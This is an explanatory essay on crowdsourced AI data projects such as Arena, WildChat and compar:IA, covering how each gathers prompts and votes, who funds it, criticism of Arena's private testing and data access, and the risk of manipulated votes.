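OpenAssistant and Aya asked volunteers to help build an assistant or a dataset that did not exist yet. Most of the larger projects since then offer an immediate benefit, usually free use of a chatbot, and collect data as people use it. Others offer public credit or authorship.

| Project | What people receive | What they supply | Who pays for it | Started |
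|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Free use of many models | Prompts and votes | Investors and AI companies | April 2023 |
| WildChat | Free use of OpenAI's models | Prompts and follow-up messages | A research institute | April 2023 |
| compar:IA | Free use of many models, side by side | Prompts and votes | The French state | October 2024 |
| Data Is Better Together | Credit and a public dataset | Ratings | Hugging Face | Early 2024 |

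### Arena: free models in return for votes

On Arena, a person types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals which models wrote them. A vote for either answer produces a ranked pair like those in OpenAssistant's data. But Arena's voters compare answers written by models, so their votes avoid the mismatch between human-written and model-written answers that OpenAssistant's team blamed for its weak results with reinforcement learning.

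Arena turns the votes into a leaderboard with the Bradley–Terry model. Reward models use the same formula to score individual answers, but Arena uses it to give each AI model a single score based on all its contests. Beating a strong opponent therefore counts for more than beating a weak one.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the site in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. Two years later it had collected more than 3 million votes on over 400 public models, according to Arena. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that it became a company in April 2025. The company took the name LMArena, raised $100 million in May, and in September began selling AI Evaluations, a service that shows AI companies and other businesses how models perform with Arena's users.

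In January 2026, LMArena raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026). It shortened its name to Arena later that month. By October it had raised a further $200 million and its valuation had reached $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

In *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, gave the site's totals in June 2026 as more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, so people usually use the models without judging them. Arena had reported about 50 million votes in January, which implies roughly 5 million a month since then. Sacra, a market research firm, puts monthly visitors at 5 million in January, so the average visitor cast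 between half a vote and one vote a month.

Arena can work with contributions as small as a single vote because each vote counts on its own, even if the voter never returns. A reply on OpenAssistant was of little use until other volunteers had reviewed and ranked it.

Arena pays for the models' answers, according to Sacra. The earlier estimate for a mid-priced model in late 2026 was 2.1 cents per answer, so a conversation with one answer from each of two models would cost 4.2 cents. Users cast one vote for every eight and a half conversations, which means Arena spends about 36 cents on free answers for each vote. A paid worker who took two minutes over the same comparison would cost about $2, including management. The 36-cent estimate excludes Arena's staff and the higher cost of longer conversations and videos.

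### Unequal access and private testing

The most detailed criticism of Arena, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), appeared in April of that year. The paper combined records of 2 million contests involving 243 models from 42 developers. It found that Arena had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

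Private testing can raise a score even if none of the versions is better than the others. If 27 equally good versions each receive a score with a random error of about 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. A fresh set of votes for the chosen version would remove this advantage. But a developer with 27 attempts would still have more chances to find a style that Arena's voters happen to like.

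The same companies also received more of the volunteers' data. Developers see the prompts Arena sends to their models, so they receive more prompts when their models appear in more contests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7 percent. On some days, Arena showed models from OpenAI or Google in up to 34 percent of contests, about ten times the highest rate for the Allen Institute for AI.

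To measure how much such data helps, the researchers trained models on mixtures with different amounts of it. Raising Arena's share from zero to 70 percent increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena's prompts, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. This is some of the best evidence that data from unpaid users can improve a model. But the training data and the test drew on the same kind of prompts, so part of the gain may be skill at pleasing Arena's users rather than general ability.

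Arena had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without announcing it, although its official list of retired models had only 47 names. Retirement can distort the scores of models that are never compared directly. If one model leaves in January and another arrives in June, Arena can compare them only through opponents both have faced. The calculation assumes that each opponent's strength stayed the same, but an opponent that is good at essays and bad at programming will look weaker if users start asking for more programs.

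The researchers recommended that Arena publish every test result permanently, limit each company to about three private versions at a time, retire open and closed models at equal rates, choose contests by how much they reduce uncertainty in the rankings, and list every model it removes. Several of the researchers had a stake in the outcome because they worked for Cohere, which had entered its own models and thought that Arena was showing one of them too rarely. The lead author had also led the paper on Aya's dataset. The researchers disclosed that Cohere had entered models and explained that it had tested private versions only for the study.

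Arena rejected much of the criticism. It said that any developer could submit models for testing, that companies choosing to submit fewer were not treated unfairly, and that the leaderboard showed scores only for models the public could use. It also said private tests helped developers learn which version people prefer. These replies answer the charge of favouritism better than the charge of unequal access to data, because a large company can afford to enter many more versions than a university can, even under identical rules.

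Arena has since started selling private testing. Through its AI Evaluations service, developers can try unreleased models on Arena's users, according to Sacra. When it became a company, LMArena promised to test every model "fairly, consistently, and with community input". Voters can't easily check whether it keeps that promise, because they see the public leaderboard but not the private results.

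### Manipulated votes

People can also try to influence the leaderboard directly. Hiding the models' names gives some protection, but a voter may recognise a model from its style or ask it who made it. Someone who wants a particular model to win could then vote for it regardless of the answers, or use software to vote many times.

A few dishonest votes can matter when models have similar scores. If a model has won 500 of 1,000 contests against equal opponents, 50 false wins raise its score by about 17 points on the Elo scale. The same 50 wins would add less than 2 points to a model that had won 5,000 of 10,000. Arena's growth therefore makes crude cheating harder for models that have been on the site for a while, but new models are more exposed because they have few votes.

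TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026), which summarises an interview with Angelopoulos, similarly suggests that tens of millions of real votes make it difficult for developers to tune their models to the leaderboard. The number of votes is a weaker defence here, because extra votes cannot remove a bias that most voters share, such as a liking for long answers with headings and bullet points. Arena's Style Control feature addresses this by adjusting the rankings for length and formatting.

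### Revenue from unpaid votes

Arena's annualised revenue, its latest rate of sales projected over a year, passed $100 million in June 2026. It could fall quickly because customers pay according to how much testing they do. At about 60 million votes a year, this revenue is roughly $1.70 per vote, close to the estimated $2 for a paid comparison. Customers are buying analysis as well as votes, but the voters' work evidently has commercial value.

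In his June announcement, Angelopoulos thanked users and told them that their votes helped "sustain a free and independent platform". He was franker with the press, saying that many people did not realise the business made money at all and "still see us as like an open-source project", according to The Next Web. Someone who votes believing that Arena is a university project is donating work on a false assumption, even if Arena has announced its funding.

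Arena releases only a small part of what it collects. LMArena's *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* reports 50 million votes since the previous spring's funding round and 145,000 contests released as open data, or about three for every thousand votes. Most of the votes are available only to Arena and, in some form, to its customers. OpenAssistant, by contrast, published nearly everything its volunteers wrote.

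Arena's customers include developers whose models it ranks, among them OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to *LMArena Raises $150 Million*. Sacra lists this as a risk to the business, because rankings that appeared to be for sale would lose their value. That gives Arena a strong reason not to sell places on the leaderboard, but less reason to avoid favours that outsiders would struggle to notice, such as showing a large customer's models more often.

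Commercialisation has not visibly discouraged voters, since the number of votes grew more than twentyfold in the 14 months after Arena became a company. Crowding-out theory would predict less harm here than at OpenAssistant, because most visitors probably come to use the models rather than from a strong wish to help, which a commercial owner could weaken. Some early voters may have left in protest, but this would not show in the totals because millions of newcomers have joined.

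### WildChat: free access in return for the conversation

WildChat gets its data from people using two free chatbots, who don't have to judge anything. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, put the chatbots on Hugging Face's website, one running on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. *WildChat* (2024) says that people needed no account, but had to accept the terms and then confirm a second message before they could chat. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) quotes that message: "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared."

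The first full release contains 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). Just under half are in English. A later version, WildChat-4.8M, runs to the end of July 2025, and its licence allows reuse with attribution. Collection was still continuing when *AI Fiction in the Wild* appeared in June 2026, more than three years after it began and over two and a half years after OpenAssistant closed.

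Few people seem to have come back often. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) removed suspicious traffic from WildChat-4.8M, leaving 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 internet addresses, about 1.4 each. Counting addresses is a poor way to count people, because a phone's address changes frequently and a whole school may share one. The later data also has huge spikes in daily conversations, which may come from automated programs. Even so, the project clearly has not depended on a core of devoted contributors.

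The offer of free access affected who came and what they asked. The chatbots required no login and lacked the usual limits on use, which would have suited people who couldn't afford a subscription, people in countries where ChatGPT was unavailable, and people who wanted to test what the model would refuse. *Trust No Bot* (2024) warns that this arrangement may have encouraged sensitive or forbidden requests. A developer who trained an assistant on all of WildChat would be preparing it for an unusual set of users.

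WildChat's users wrote the prompts and OpenAI's models wrote the answers, so anyone who uses the conversations for supervised fine-tuning is training on distilled data. The prompts show what people actually ask. Because a model answered every prompt immediately, WildChat avoided OpenAssistant's backlog of unanswered prompts, but it also had no human-written replies.

### compar:IA: a public service

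The French Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate run a site much like Arena to collect more French data for training language models, because most public collections are overwhelmingly English. Users compare two unnamed models, react to individual answers or vote on the whole conversation, and then learn the models' names and an estimate of the electricity used (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026).

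compar:IA opened in October 2024. By 7 February 2026, more than 300,000 visitors had submitted over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, an average of about two prompts and less than one vote each. About 89 percent of the data was in French. Users did not need an account and received no payment, rankings or badges, so the site collected these preferences without the gamification that OpenAssistant and Aya relied on.

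Some of the participation was less spontaneous than this suggests. Schools and universities use the site widely, and science and education together account for 32 percent of prompt topics. Pix, a national service that teaches and certifies digital skills, has added compar:IA to its AI course, and the team expected more than 1.5 million students to use it through the course in 2026. Any who vote because the course requires it would be unpaid but not really volunteers. If each student cast one vote, they would produce six times as many votes as the site had collected by February.

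Teaching may explain why compar:IA's users judge answers so often. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) describes a July 2026 release with 641,277 conversation turns and about 208,000 reactions, or roughly one for every three turns. Arena's users vote once for every eight or nine conversations, each of which can have several turns. Someone on Arena may just want help with an email, whereas lessons and workshops about comparing models presumably end with a comparison.

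Software removes any conversation in which it finds personal information, about 5 percent of the total, and the team publishes the rest under the French state's open licence. By February, 778 people had asked for access on Hugging Face, and the same data was available without a request on the government's own site. Of 25 people who answered a survey about how they used the data, about eight were training models.

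Developers can't train on all of it. Many commercial models come with the same kind of restriction that affected Alpaca, so the team allows those models' answers to be used only for analysis and evaluation. A vote can't be used to train a reward model if either answer is restricted. Of the 104 models on the site in February, 29 were proprietary. If the site paired models at random, about 52 percent of the pairs would contain no proprietary model, and some open-weight models carry restrictions too.

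At first, the cloud companies Scaleway and OVH, as well as Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, donated credits to pay for the models' answers. The project later began paying for the answers from its own budget so that it would not depend on donors. The cost is small for a government. Two answers to each of 600,000 prompts would cost about $25,000 at 2.1 cents per answer, which is probably less than a year's salary for one of the developers.

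### Short drives and language projects

Hugging Face and Argilla asked for more deliberate help in Data Is Better Together, a project they began in early 2024. Argilla was a Spanish company that made data-labelling software, and Hugging Face bought it that June. In the first drive, 314 people rated the quality of 10,331 prompts, some written by people and others by models. That averages about 33 prompts each, or about an hour or less of work if each rating took a minute or two.

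In later drives, people chose between pairs of generated images or rated the educational value of web pages in their own languages. The web-page drive aimed for 1,000 rated pages per language, a target that a few committed speakers could reach. Hugging Face supplied the website, staff and storage, and published the results openly. Participants got credit and could see a public dataset grow.

Unlike OpenAssistant, a short drive doesn't need to keep volunteers for months or maintain a service for them afterwards. But it collects less. Ten thousand ratings can help to filter or test a dataset but would be a small part of one, and a rating contains far less information than a written answer.

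Volunteer work on languages also continued after Aya, but much of it moved away from writing answers. For *Kaleidoscope* (2025), members of the research community around Aya's organisers gathered 20,911 exam questions in 18 languages, many with pictures, to test models rather than train them. Cohere's research arm supported the work, and the dataset is public.

SEACrowd, a network of researchers that focuses on South-East Asian languages, gives contributors points for cataloguing datasets, writing code to load them or, in a later project, supplying pictures of local food, places and customs. Those with enough points become co-authors of the resulting paper. OpenAssistant's points earned contributors a place on a leaderboard that disappeared with the website, whereas authorship is useful to a student applying for a job or a doctorate. It probably appeals much less to older people who know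 the language well but have no use for a publication.

compar:IA is expanding in this direction too. It has offered its interface in other languages since November 2025, and the team planned to begin publishing data from Denmark. Danish accounted for only 1,240 prompts by early February. A government can pay for a site in its national language for years, but that is less help to speakers of languages such as Wolof or Kurdish, which have many speakers in countries where another language dominates official business.

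### Motivation or a funded host

The longest-lasting projects appeal to different motives, but each has an organisation that pays people to run it. Investors and customers fund Arena, a research institute supports WildChat, and a ministry supports compar:IA. These projects don't have to find unpaid successors for tired founders, which OpenAssistant's organisers tried and failed to do.

Money for computing seems to matter less than money for staff, since compar:IA's answers cost little by the estimate above. Arena is an exception because two answers for each of its 700 million conversations would cost about $29 million, which no group of volunteers could have paid.

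A funded host does not guarantee that a project will survive. Yupp raised $33 million but shut down in March 2026, according to The Next Web. It also showed people several models' answers side by side, but it rewarded them for their ratings. Failory's *Paid to Use AI* explains that users spent credits on prompts and earned credits by giving feedback, and that some users could later exchange credits for money. Yupp also had to compete with a better-known site that offered its models for free, so its failure alone can't show that paying users was the mistake.

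These sites also depend on motivation, but they need a steady supply of people who want the service, rather than people who care about open data enough to return every week. That supply could run out. Free access to GPT-4 was a rare offer in 2023, when OpenAI charged $20 a month for it. Far better chatbots are now widely available for free, so a new project like WildChat would have to offer something else. Arena still offers a choice of many models, including expensive ones for images and video, and its traffic was growing in 2026.

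The exchange also limits what kind of data a site can obtain. People who use a chatbot produce prompts without extra effort and may add a vote, but they have no reason to write answers, because they came to get them. Arena, WildChat and compar:IA together have hundreds of millions of conversations but hardly any answers written by people. None of these projects has collected such answers on a scale similar to what volunteers wrote for Aya and OpenAssistant.

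Users' corrections to an assistant's answers might come closest to the demonstrations that volunteers wrote. A nurse who asks an assistant for a patient leaflet and finds a wrong dose will fix it before printing, whether or not anyone collects the result. If a site let her save the corrected leaflet and agree to share it, she would contribute most of a demonstration while doing her own work. Drafty's unpaid visitors made their accurate edits under similar conditions.
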